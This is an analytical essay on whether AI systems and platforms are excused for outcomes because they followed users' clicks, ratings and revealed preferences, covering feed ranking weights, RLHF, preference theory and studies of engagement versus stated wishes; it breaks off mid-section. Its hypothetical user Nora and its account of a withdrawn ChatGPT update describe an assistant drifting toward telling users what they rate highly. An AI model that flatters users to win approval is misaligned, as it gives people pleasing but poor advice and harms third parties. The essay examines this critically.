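# The Revealed-Interest Defence: When Following Users' Own Signals Excuses an AI System

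## What the defence claims and the best case for it

The revealed-interest defence holds that an AI system, or the company behind it, is not to blame for an outcome because the system only responded to, or amplified, signals that its users really gave. Social media companies have long answered complaints about their feeds this way, and the makers of chatbots can now do the same. The name comes from economics, where a revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, while a stated preference is what the person reports when asked.

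A signal is any user behaviour that a system records and learns from, such as a click, a thumbs-up, time spent, a return visit or the wording of a request. Amplification means responding to a signal by giving a person more of something than they would otherwise have encountered. Both words can make the process sound more automatic than it is, so an account of the engineering comes first.

### How a signal becomes behaviour

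When X, formerly Twitter, released much of its ranking code in 2023, it became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of that code. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops any that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, makes a few adjustments and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

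score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The probabilities (p) are based on what users have done, but the company chooses the weights (w), which strongly affect the ranking. Under the 2023 figures that Bekavac and Mayer cite, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it, and a 4 per cent chance of liking post B and a 3 per cent chance of replying to it. If a like is worth 1, A scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37 and B scores 0.04 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.85, so B ranks first. If replies and likes counted equally, A would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.07. X left its working weights out of the 2025 release but published weights in August 2026. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that these cut the weight on a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. Such a change can reorder users' feeds even when their behaviour stays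 the same.

Language models usually learn from people's preferences less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks this method into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict what people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

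In the standard version the reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point gap between two answers' scores means a 73 per cent chance that a person will choose the higher-scored one, and a two-point gap means an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Whether an answer is true affects its score only as far as it affected those choices. As Lambert points out, the winning answer only has to beat the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

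Ordinary users also contribute, most often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies use these ratings only to evaluate a model, and others train on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that added thumbs data to several other reward signals. It explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the model behaves, and here too the company sets the weights.

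A feed ranks posts using predictions about the particular person who will see them, but a chatbot user's thumbs-up is pooled with other people's feedback. Lambert reports that professional workforces now generate the preference datasets for the most popular models. Training on pooled feedback gives the model a general disposition towards all users. An individual user has more direct influence within a conversation, where the model responds to the wording of the request and, in products with a memory, to what the user said in earlier conversations. If a company says that its assistant followed the user's signals, it is fair to ask whether those signals came from that user or from other people.

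### Two senses of "interest"

The word "interest" can mean what holds a person's attention or what is good for that person, as in "the lease is not in the tenant's interest."

Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, illustrates the gap with a schoolteacher who recommended a three-volume history of government to a pupil, knowing which other books he had enjoyed. The teacher thought, roughly, that reading it would help the boy become a better version of himself. A video feed that chooses the next clip because he will probably keep watching is selecting for something different, even if both recommendations could be described as something he would find interesting.

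The defence has a modest and an ambitious form. In the modest form, a company says that it gave people what held their attention, and that whether this was good for them was their own affair. In the ambitious form, it says that what it gave them must have been good for them, since they kept choosing it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, came close to the ambitious form in February 2026, when he testified in a Los Angeles trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict and harm children. According to the Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), he defended the "basic assumption" that if something is valuable, people will use it more.

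People may well use something more if it is valuable to them, but the ambitious defence depends on the converse, that if people use something more, it is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, challenged this inference by asking whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg answered that he didn't think that applied here, but whether it did was a large part of the dispute at trial.

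The developer has interests too, which complicate both forms of the defence. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) observes that a user in a long series of conversations cannot reliably tell whether the replies serve them or the developer's wish to keep them engaged.

### Clegg's essay

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, stated the defence clearly and publicly in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He was responding to several hostile portrayals, including a Netflix documentary that imagines engineers in a control room turning dials to manipulate a teenage boy through his phone. He objected that such stories make people into "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". He argued that the user and the company make a feed together, as his subtitle, "It Takes Two to Tango", suggests.

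Clegg's best argument was that private messaging apps such as Signal and iMessage also carry polarising material, even though they have no ranking algorithm. The Independent's *Nick Clegg wrote 5000 words about your Facebook news feed* quotes his conclusion that we should "look at ourselves in the mirror" before we blame machines. The same article gives the good reply that messaging apps cannot spread a message as fast or as widely as a feed can, and that when WhatsApp came close, the company cut its forwarding limit from 250 people to 20. Clegg's comparison is decent evidence that the appetite for polarising material exists without ranking, but it is little evidence of how much ranking amplifies that material, which was the critics' complaint.

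In Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*, Clegg said that Facebook's ranking drew on thousands of signals, including surveys about what people found meaningful. He argued that a company hoping to keep its users for 10 or 20 years had no incentive to feed them a "sugar rush" for 10 or 20 extra minutes of their time. He also said that Facebook reduced the distribution of sensational and misleading posts. These points favour the company but are hard to reconcile with the defence. A company that demotes what people click on is already using its own judgement about what they should see, so it cannot claim that it has no judgement to use.

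In *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's myth of the empowered user*, the media scholar Elinor Carmi (2021) called the user in Clegg's essay a fantasy. That user understands the controls and trains the algorithm to suit herself, but Carmi argued that few people can keep up with what platforms collect and change.

Zuckerberg has been blunter than Clegg, and about AI in particular. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, he said that Meta steers its assistant by the value people report, what they say they want and "what their revealed preferences are". When Patel asked how to keep relationships with AI healthy, Zuckerberg replied that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. When you think someone's habit is bad and they think it is valuable, he said, usually "they're right and you're wrong".

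### The four premises

Behind these statements lies an argument that nobody in the industry seems to have written out in full. Put as fairly as possible, it has four premises:

1. The signal shows what the user wants.
2. The system followed the signal and did not make it.
3. Giving people what they want by these means is not manipulation.
4. A competent person who acts this way has accepted the result.

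The conclusion is that the system, or the company, is blameless for what followed.

All four conditions have to hold. Without the first, the company has served people something they never wanted. The second rules out a supplier who creates a craving and then cites it as a defence. The third rules out manipulation, because a confidence trickster also gives people what they want at the time. Manipulation here means influence, other than force or honest reason-giving, that bypasses, tricks or pressures a person's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. The fourth makes the user responsible for the result, and it fails when the user is a small child.

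The argument works in an easy case. A man has loved horror films since he was a teenager. He joins a film service, watches horror to the end, rates it highly and says in a survey that he wants more. The service puts horror at the top of his screen. It labels the films accurately and lets him search for anything else or cancel with two clicks. One night a film gives him bad dreams.

Nobody should blame the service. His behaviour and his stated wishes both match his reflective preference, which is what he would want for himself after informed and unhurried thought. He liked horror before he subscribed, the service hides nothing about the offer, and any horror fan knows that bad dreams are a risk. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* mostly criticises engagement as a target, but it accepts that there is no conflict in cases like this, where feedback tracks the user's benefit, because loyalty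 then requires optimising on that feedback. Much everyday personalisation is probably like this, and a critic who treats every use of engagement data as exploitation has to explain what went wrong here.

### Justification, excuse and who is cleared

"Blameless" can mean justified or excused. A justified act is not wrong, as when a surgeon cuts a patient open to remove a tumour. An excused act is wrong, but the agent is not to blame for it, or is less to blame, as when a nurse gives a harmful drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle.

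The film service has a justification, meaning that it did nothing wrong and may carry on. Many uses of the defence are better read as excuses. In these cases the company made a harmful recommendation that it should not have made, but it had only the user's behaviour to go on and could not have known. Once the company learns that a signal is misleading, ignorance excuses only what it did before, just as the nurse must stop using the bottle once she learns about the label. Companies tend to confuse excuse with justification, pleading ignorance about the past in words that would also permit them to continue.

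It also matters whether the defence is meant to clear the system, the developer who built and trained it, or the deployer who offers it to the public, which may be a separate firm that licenses the model. Clearing the system is easy but achieves little, because hardly anyone wants to blame an algorithm. "The algorithm only followed the signal" can be true even though people at the company decided which signals to count and how much weight to give a reply. Slow Boring compares this to journalism, where an editor who runs a dumb headline because readers click on it has explained the decision but is still responsible for it. OpenAI accepted this kind of responsibility after withdrawing its ChatGPT update, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". The legal versions of the defence each divide responsibility differently.

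### The case for the defence

The most respectable precedent for the defence is John Stuart Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. One of his reasons is that an ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, and outsiders who interfere work from general rules that often fit the case badly. The other is the value of running one's own life, mistakes included.

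Mill was writing about compulsion, however, and a company that declines to recommend something compels nobody. The defender's best answer is that a feed has to put something first. If it does not go by what users do, it must go by somebody's opinion of what is good for them, applied to millions of strangers, and that looks uncomfortably like the moral supervision Mill feared. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI should support human flourishing, leaves open who would have the standing to define it. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) addresses the same worry about its own proposal by letting users choose how much a model pushes back, see the reasons and override the setting, but it concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. This concession seems right, and it supports the defence because it means a company has no neutral setting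 to retreat to, though it also counts against any company that describes its present setting as neutral.

Mill supports the defence less than he first appears to. Late in the same book he considers people who make a living by encouraging others in habits that harm them, such as the keepers of gambling houses, and finds arguments on both sides. He says that alcohol dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness is a real evil, which justifies the state in imposing restrictions on them. The drinker's liberty therefore does not settle what the seller may do to encourage the drinking. Mill's principle is also limited to choices that mainly affect the chooser, and many outcomes of AI systems fall on people who gave no signal.

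Joel Feinberg, the American legal philosopher, developed the consent side of the argument in *Harm to Self* (1986). He started from the old maxim that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it. He rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a person's voluntary choice for that person's own good. He accepted soft paternalism, which intervenes only when a choice is not voluntary enough, or for long enough to find out whether it is. This is the best philosophical support for the fourth premise, but Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree and requires more of it for choices that are riskier and less reversible, so two clicks may be enough for a low-risk choice such as a horror film.

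Economists make a similar argument from consumer sovereignty, the idea that consumers' choices should decide what an economy produces. On this view, a firm that serves revealed demand is doing its job, and it will lose customers to competitors if it serves people badly. Zuckerberg made this argument at the 2026 trial, asking that if people feel they are not having a good experience, "why would they keep using the product?" (Michigan Public, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026). The argument is strong where people notice that a product harms them and can leave without losing much. It is weaker where their friends are all on the same platform or the harm is slow. Slow Boring observes that a paid newsletter can hardly survive on guilty pleasures, since readers have to decide to pay for it, whereas users of a free feed make no such decision.

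Developers can also plead ignorance, often truthfully. A company with a billion users knows a lot about what they click on but very little about their marriages. To learn more, it would have to follow people over months and ask intrusive questions. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* acknowledges that such follow-ups can be biased and sparse and could encourage surveillance, but argues that optimizing for engagement and retention, as companies do now, also shapes people's long-run outcomes, and that nobody audits it. Ignorance is a good reason for a company to be cautious about overruling people, but whether it excuses harm depends on how hard the company tried to find out. Clegg's surveys are evidence that a company can at least ask its users.

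The most sophisticated support comes from the economist Robert Sugden, in "The Opportunity Criterion" (2004) and *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Sugden accepts that people's preferences shift with mood and framing and often contradict one another, which is usually awkward for believers in consumer choice. Behavioural economists tend to respond by looking for the preferences a person would have without such errors, then steering the person towards them. Sugden doubts that people have an inner rational self with such preferences, so he values opportunity instead. He argues that people have reason to want a wide range of options, including options they may later wish they had not taken, so long as they regard their past and future choices as their own. A supplier who adds to that range serves them without having to know what is good for them.

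If Sugden is right, showing that users are inconsistent is not enough to defeat the defence. But his argument concerns the range of options, and a ranking system mostly changes their order, so the argument applies best to products whose users can easily bypass the ranking. Platformer reports that Facebook long kept its option to sort posts by date in obscure menus, then moved it to the top of the feed in 2021. By Sugden's standard, the move was an improvement regardless of what people then chose to read.

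This argument assumes that the wants come from the user. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith denied this for a large class of goods. He argued that producers create wants through advertising, which he called the dependence effect, and that an industry cannot claim credit for satisfying desires it has produced. His argument directly challenges the second premise.

Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that the conclusion does not follow. He argued that apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn nearly all their wants from those around them. Nobody is born wanting novels or string quartets, but that does not make them worthless. Hayek accepted that producers influence taste, but held that each is one influence among many and that none can determine what a particular person will want. The philosopher Robert Arrington added in "Advertising and Behavior Control" (1982) that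 a desire prompted by an advertisement can still be a person's own if the person is content to have it on reflection. In his view, making a purchase more likely is far from controlling the purchaser.

Hayek and Arrington were right about the general point: an outside origin does not discredit a want, since almost all wants have one. But half of Hayek's reply was a factual claim about the advertising of his day, when magazine publishers showed every reader the same page and could not watch any of them read it. A system that records how one person responds and adjusts its next offer to that person is a different kind of influence, and whether it remains only one influence among many depends on the product.

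### A harder case

The following example can be used to test each premise. Nora, a competent adult, has fallen out with her brother. Most evenings for two months, she tells a general-purpose AI assistant the latest thing he has said or done and asks whether she should cut him off. The assistant sometimes agrees that she should, and sometimes suggests waiting or asks how he might see it. She gives a thumbs-up to the replies that agree and a thumbs-down to the rest, and sometimes rewords the question and asks again. The assistant keeps a memory of earlier conversations, and the company uses users' thumbs ratings in training. Over time, the assistant agrees with her more often. Eventually she stops answering her brother's calls. Nobody at the company intended this or knew about it.

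Nora's use of the product is ordinary. Zuckerberg told Patel that one of the main uses of Meta's assistant was already talking through difficult conversations, such as those with a girlfriend or a boss. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had seen a year earlier.

The defence supports the company on several points. Nora showed what she wanted dozens of times, and the ratings were her own. She already had the quarrel before she typed anything. The assistant gave its opinion openly because she asked for it, and she knew she was talking to software. She is an adult and can decide for herself whom she speaks to.

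Nora's case is harder than the horror fan's. Enjoyment is most of what a horror film is for, so a viewer who enjoyed one largely got what he wanted. Nora asked a question, and advice can please the person who gets it and still be bad. Her brother, who bears much of the result, never gave the system any signal. The story so far also leaves out several facts that could change the verdict: how her brother had really behaved, what Nora would want after a calm month away from the subject, whether she or the system first suggested a complete break, and whether she was lonely or unwell during those evenings.

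## Checking whether the signal shows what the person wants

Nora freely gave dozens of thumbs-ups. The defence's first premise is that these ratings show what she wanted. They do show that she liked the replies when she read them, but we need a further inference to conclude that she wanted more replies like them, and another to conclude that they were good for her. Economists and philosophers have argued about both inferences since the 1930s.

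### From a choice to a preference

Economists once explained purchases by utility, a kind of satisfaction that nobody could observe. In 1938, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice instead, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". A woman who buys tea when she could have had coffee for the same money has then revealed a preference for tea. The theory requires only that her choices be consistent. If she picks tea when coffee is available, she should not pick coffee on another day when she could have had tea.

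If preferring a video means only choosing it, the first premise is true whatever the company shows people, so it excuses nothing. By this definition, a man who cannot put his phone down at two in the morning prefers to hold it simply because he is holding it. The premise can matter morally only if it treats a preference as a state of mind and a click as evidence of it. According to the encyclopedia, most economists have not followed Samuelson's definition. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real phenomena that scientists infer from evidence, much as physicists infer electrons.

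Inferring what a person wants from their clicks requires some assumptions. The person must have decided to click, rather than clicked by accident or reflex. They must have known roughly what they would get, since a click on a misleading headline shows only what they hoped to read. And if there was something they would have liked better, the system must have offered it, because watching the best of ten dull videos shows only that they preferred it to the other nine.

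Even a real preference may reveal little about the chooser's own welfare. Sen (1973) made this point in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a moral code. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour will conclude that each wants to spare the other, when each may only be following the code. Similarly, suppose a woman reads every post by a friend whose husband is dying. She does it out of loyalty, and would be appalled if her feed began showing her posts about other people's dying husbands.

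Hausman (2012), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, finds two main interpretations of preference rankings in Sen's work. A ranking may represent a person's choices or what the person expects to gain from each option. Hausman denies that preferences can be defined by expected gain. If he is right, the ambitious form of the defence needs a separate argument linking what people choose to what benefits them. At a minimum, the preference would have to concern the person's own life, rest on true beliefs and survive some reflection.

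### Wanting to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of how people can disown their desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette. He may also have a second-order desire, a desire about his desires, such as wishing he did not want to smoke. When he smokes out of craving despite that wish, Frankfurt describes him as a bystander to the forces that move him.

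Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that feeds frustrate second-order desires by design because they rely on behaviour that reflects those desires poorly. He imagines skipping one video and then stopping at another for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more, or this one may merely have caught his eye, and he has no preference between the two. He may think it a waste of time and wish for videos like the one he skipped, or for something different from either. He may have been watching it with loathing, or his spouse may have started talking to him. The system records twelve seconds in every case. Brown cites Sen's remark that inferring preferences takes introspection and discussion as well as the "mere observation of actual choices".

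Brown is right about twelve seconds, but he goes too far in concluding that systems cannot infer second-order preferences from behaviour. Over three months, the spouse's interruptions will average out. Some behaviour also shows inner conflict, such as deleting an app at midnight and reinstalling it at breakfast. But more data does not correct an error that always runs in the same direction. A user who regrets every late-night session can leave almost the same record as one who enjoys them all.

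In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's account on the grounds that a second-order desire is only another desire, and asked why it should count as what the person really wants. A man brought up to be ashamed of pop music may wish he did not like it, and he may be better off ignoring the wish. The test should therefore require a reflective preference, formed with information and time, and not just any misgiving a person has about their own tastes.

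### Two selves sharing one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been kind if it had held salad.

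A simplified case shows why the mistake matters. Suppose that after each item a user goes on to another with probability p. The expected number of items is then 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p). Now compare two feeds, where an item's net value is its worth to the user on reflection, minus the worth of what else she could have done with the time.

- Feed A has p = 0.9 and a net value of 0.05 an item. She sees 10 items on average, worth 0.5 in total.
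- Feed B has p = 0.5 and a net value of 0.5 an item. She sees 2 items on average, worth 1 in total.

A company that judges feeds by session length will choose feed A, which keeps the user there five times as long but does her half as much good.

The full model gives the user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one automatically. Only when it does not appeal does the reflective self get to decide whether to stop. A session therefore has a stretch that she wants, followed by a stretch in which she has had enough but keeps going:

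session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

q is the chance that her reflective self still wants more after each item, v is the average value of an item, and W is what the time is worth to her elsewhere. The letter p now stands for the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. The following figures use v = 1.5 and W = 1.

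| Feed | q | p | Items she wants | Items after that | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Better content | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish content | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish content | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Two changes each lengthen the session from five items to six, but one makes her better off and the other worse off. The company cannot tell which has happened from the length of the session. In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the user's net value is exactly zero at the setting with the longest sessions. If moreishness rises any further, she quits "cold turkey", and the company loses her when her engagement is at its highest.

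The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, and goes wrong because it treats time spent as a measure of happiness. That could be a real excuse for a company that made the mistake honestly, though the excuse gets weaker the longer the mistake has been documented in print. The model also supports a more favourable view of engagement than critics sometimes take, because when moreish content is also more valuable, time and benefit rise together up to a point. The model assumes, without arguing for it, that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. Sugden, who doubts that people have an inner rational self, would ask why the self that enjoys the crisps does not count.

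Clegg suggested that users could train the feed to serve them better. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what that would take. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer who distracts her. Suppose the singer's tracks keep her listening for ten songs on average and the calm ones for four. The algorithm, which maximises listening, gets more listening from the calm music only if she turns the singer down more than 60 per cent of the time. Each time she does, she gives up some pleasure now for a better feed later, so only a user who looks far enough ahead will find this worthwhile. Shirali shows that a small extra signal, such as a button that means "not this", can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look.

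Return visits seem to be better evidence than long sessions that an app benefits its users. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so a user who keeps coming back must be gaining something. This gives some support to the point Zuckerberg made at trial when he asked why unhappy people would keep using the product. But feed A also has a positive net value, so users would return to it even though feed B would serve them twice as well. Inferring benefit from return visits also assumes that people correctly forecast their own use, and that staying away from an app leaves them as well off as if it did not exist. Economists have now tested both assumptions.

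### What people choose for themselves in advance

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with 1,933 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. Each installed an app that measured phone use, and some also received a tool for setting daily limits on particular apps, with each limit taking effect the next day. Nobody paid this group to use the tool, but 89 per cent did, and their social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which people with full self-control would have no reason to do.

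Another group received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 39 per cent, and six weeks after the payments ended they still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests habit, meaning that use today makes use tomorrow more likely. Allcott and colleagues combine both results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Participants' forecasts of their own phone use, on which the return-visit argument depends, were also consistently too low.

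Individuals varied widely around these averages. For 22 per cent of participants, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day, while for 13 per cent they added more than 100. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. People can also overuse something and still benefit greatly from it overall. The researchers put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of a single platform's total value to consumers range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

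The figures have limitations. The participants volunteered, and the researchers guided them through setting their time limits, which probably increased the effect. The study also predates the boom in short videos. But it is good evidence that time spent, taken alone, overstates what many people want. A defender should take this evidence seriously because setting a limit is also behaviour. A company that appeals to revealed preference has to explain why it counts time spent scrolling but ignores the limits people set.

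A person's signals can mislead for reasons other than weakness of will. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which more than 1,000 American college students said how much money they would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The answers had real stakes, because the researchers would later offer some students a random amount and hold them to what they had said. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual standard in economics, the students benefited a lot from the apps.

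The researchers then asked students how much they would value having all participants at their university, themselves included, deactivate together. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus. When the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, the average value stayed positive. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common reason people gave for continuing to use a platform they wished did not exist was the fear of missing out.

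A student may be right to stay on Instagram while all her friends are there, and also right to wish it would vanish for everyone, so these students need not have been weak or confused. The student's daily visits show that she prefers being on the app to being the only one off it, but not that it has improved her life, which the ambitious form of the defence requires.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people willing to consider quitting may like the apps less than other users do. When asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, well below the 60 per cent who would pay to switch it off on campus. Even a third is a lot for a product people open every day. In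 the same survey, 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without navigation apps.

### What people say when someone asks

Researchers can also ask users about what a system shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

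Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better than those in the plain list, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they valued the political tweets that the ranking chose less than those in the plain list, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger, by 0.47, and hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked timeline kept people on the site longer.

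Across all tweets, the ranking did slightly better than a plain list at showing people what they said they wanted, so the audit does not show that engagement is a worthless signal. But for one kind of content, people responded to tweets they said they would rather not see. This gap is modest, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, but a company that looked only at the overall average would miss it.

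*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked for a similar gap among Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react by instinct. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave clearly more coins to reliable sources, but they had not engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones. One participant complained of once getting a flood of conspiracy theory posts after liking a single one.

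The interviews help show how people explain such a gap, but the study cannot be used to estimate how common it is, because the final sample was only 20 people and Kim and colleagues deliberately left out those who showed no gap. They counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the first feed and then gave that category one coin or none. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so a single coin is weak evidence that someone wanted to avoid it. The design also compared hurried reactions with unhurried judgements, which will differ in almost anyone.

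### The trouble with asking

A defender of the company can reasonably reply that people's reports about themselves are also unreliable, often in a flattering direction. Some people tell pollsters they voted when they didn't. People asked about their ideal feed may describe the feed of the person they want others to think they are. If a man says he wants documentaries but watches comedies every night, perhaps he really wants comedies and said documentaries because it seemed the more respectable answer.

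Reported satisfaction can also mislead. According to research cited in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), controls that do nothing may still make users more satisfied, while users may not notice large effects from controls that work. A company could therefore improve its survey results without improving its feed.

Following stated preferences would not necessarily give people healthier content either. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged, putting those the person wanted most at the top. The new timelines were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

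More hopefully, Kim and colleagues found that the feeds their participants built contained about as wide a mix of political sources as a feed ranked by engagement. But those participants were designing a feed for an invented character during a recorded interview, from a pool the researchers had deliberately balanced. These conditions make it very easy for people to present themselves as good citizens. Milli's participants judged real tweets from their own timelines, so their answers are the better guide to what would happen, though 20 tweets is a very small pool to choose from.

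Because surveys are unreliable, a critic cannot refute the first premise just by producing one in which users disown their habits. But the unreliability of surveys does not support the premise either, since it does not make clicks more reliable. Clicks tend to exaggerate the appeal of whatever is gripping, and survey answers tend to exaggerate the appeal of whatever is respectable. The premise is about as secure as it can be when the two agree, as they did for the horror fan, but it needs further investigation when they conflict.

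### Checks a judge can make

The simplest check is to ask users later. A company can draw a random sample of people, wait a week or more, and ask whether, knowing what they know now, they would want more of particular things they saw or did. The sample has to include people who have left, because those who stayed with a bad product will rate it too highly. People have less chance to flatter themselves when asked about the hour of videos they watched last Tuesday than when asked about their ideal feed.

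Another check is to offer people an easy way to stop and see who takes it. This avoids the weakness of surveys, because the user has to do something. Allcott and colleagues note that most large platforms already have time limits but bury them in menus, so few people use them, and low take-up there proves little. A fair trial would show the offer to users directly, let them choose for tomorrow rather than for the next minute, and keep that choice in force. In their experiment, the researchers gave some participants limits that they could extend only after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes, on the theory that a temptation may pass in that time. If users clearly see such an offer and turn it down, the company has much better evidence of what they want than any amount of scrolling could provide.

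People who can easily close their accounts may still be in a collective trap, where each stays to avoid losing touch with friends, so their continued use may not show that they want the product. When a product depends on everyone else using it, the judge should also ask whether people would prefer that the whole group go without it.

The judge can then compare each person's rating of an item at the time with their regret about the same item afterwards. The judge needs to break down the results by type of content and type of user, because an overall average will hide a gap like the one Milli and colleagues found in political tweets. The question about regret also needs to separate regret about the outcome from regret about the choice. The horror fan may regret the film that gave him nightmares and still think it was reasonable to watch it. Only regret about the choice counts against the premise,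 and a person has it if they would not choose the same way again even with the same information and the same odds.

Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive product features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if they would choose in advance to have more of it. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company that has measured only time does not know which it has built. That ignorance is a poor excuse, because a follow-up survey is cheap for a company that already runs experiments on millions of people.

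Nora's case needs only a few of these questions. Her ratings record how each reply felt on a bad evening. Somebody would have to ask her after a calm month whether she had wanted someone to share her anger or a second opinion, and whether she would still rate the replies the same way. She might stand by every thumbs-up, since her brother may have treated her badly. She might also say that she kept rewording the question because she hoped the assistant would talk her out of it.

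## Checking whether the system shaped the signal it follows

The defence's second premise is that the system followed the signal and did not create it. This premise could fail even if Nora stood by every thumbs-up after a calm month, because the assistant might have helped cause the wishes behind them.

A system can match the signal it follows, amplify it or help produce it. Suppose a man listens to jazz on a music service. The service matches his signal if it plays him about as much jazz as he would have looked for himself. It amplifies the signal if it fills every playlist with jazz because he once played two albums. It helps produce the signal if he came to like jazz only because the service kept playing it. In all three cases the company can truthfully say that he chose to listen, so a record of his choices does not show which case applies.

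### Amplification without a change of taste

Suppose a feed gives one topic 10 per cent of its slots. The user clicks on 12 per cent of the posts about that topic and 10 per cent of all other posts, and these rates never change. After each round, the system sets the topic's share of slots to its share of that round's clicks.

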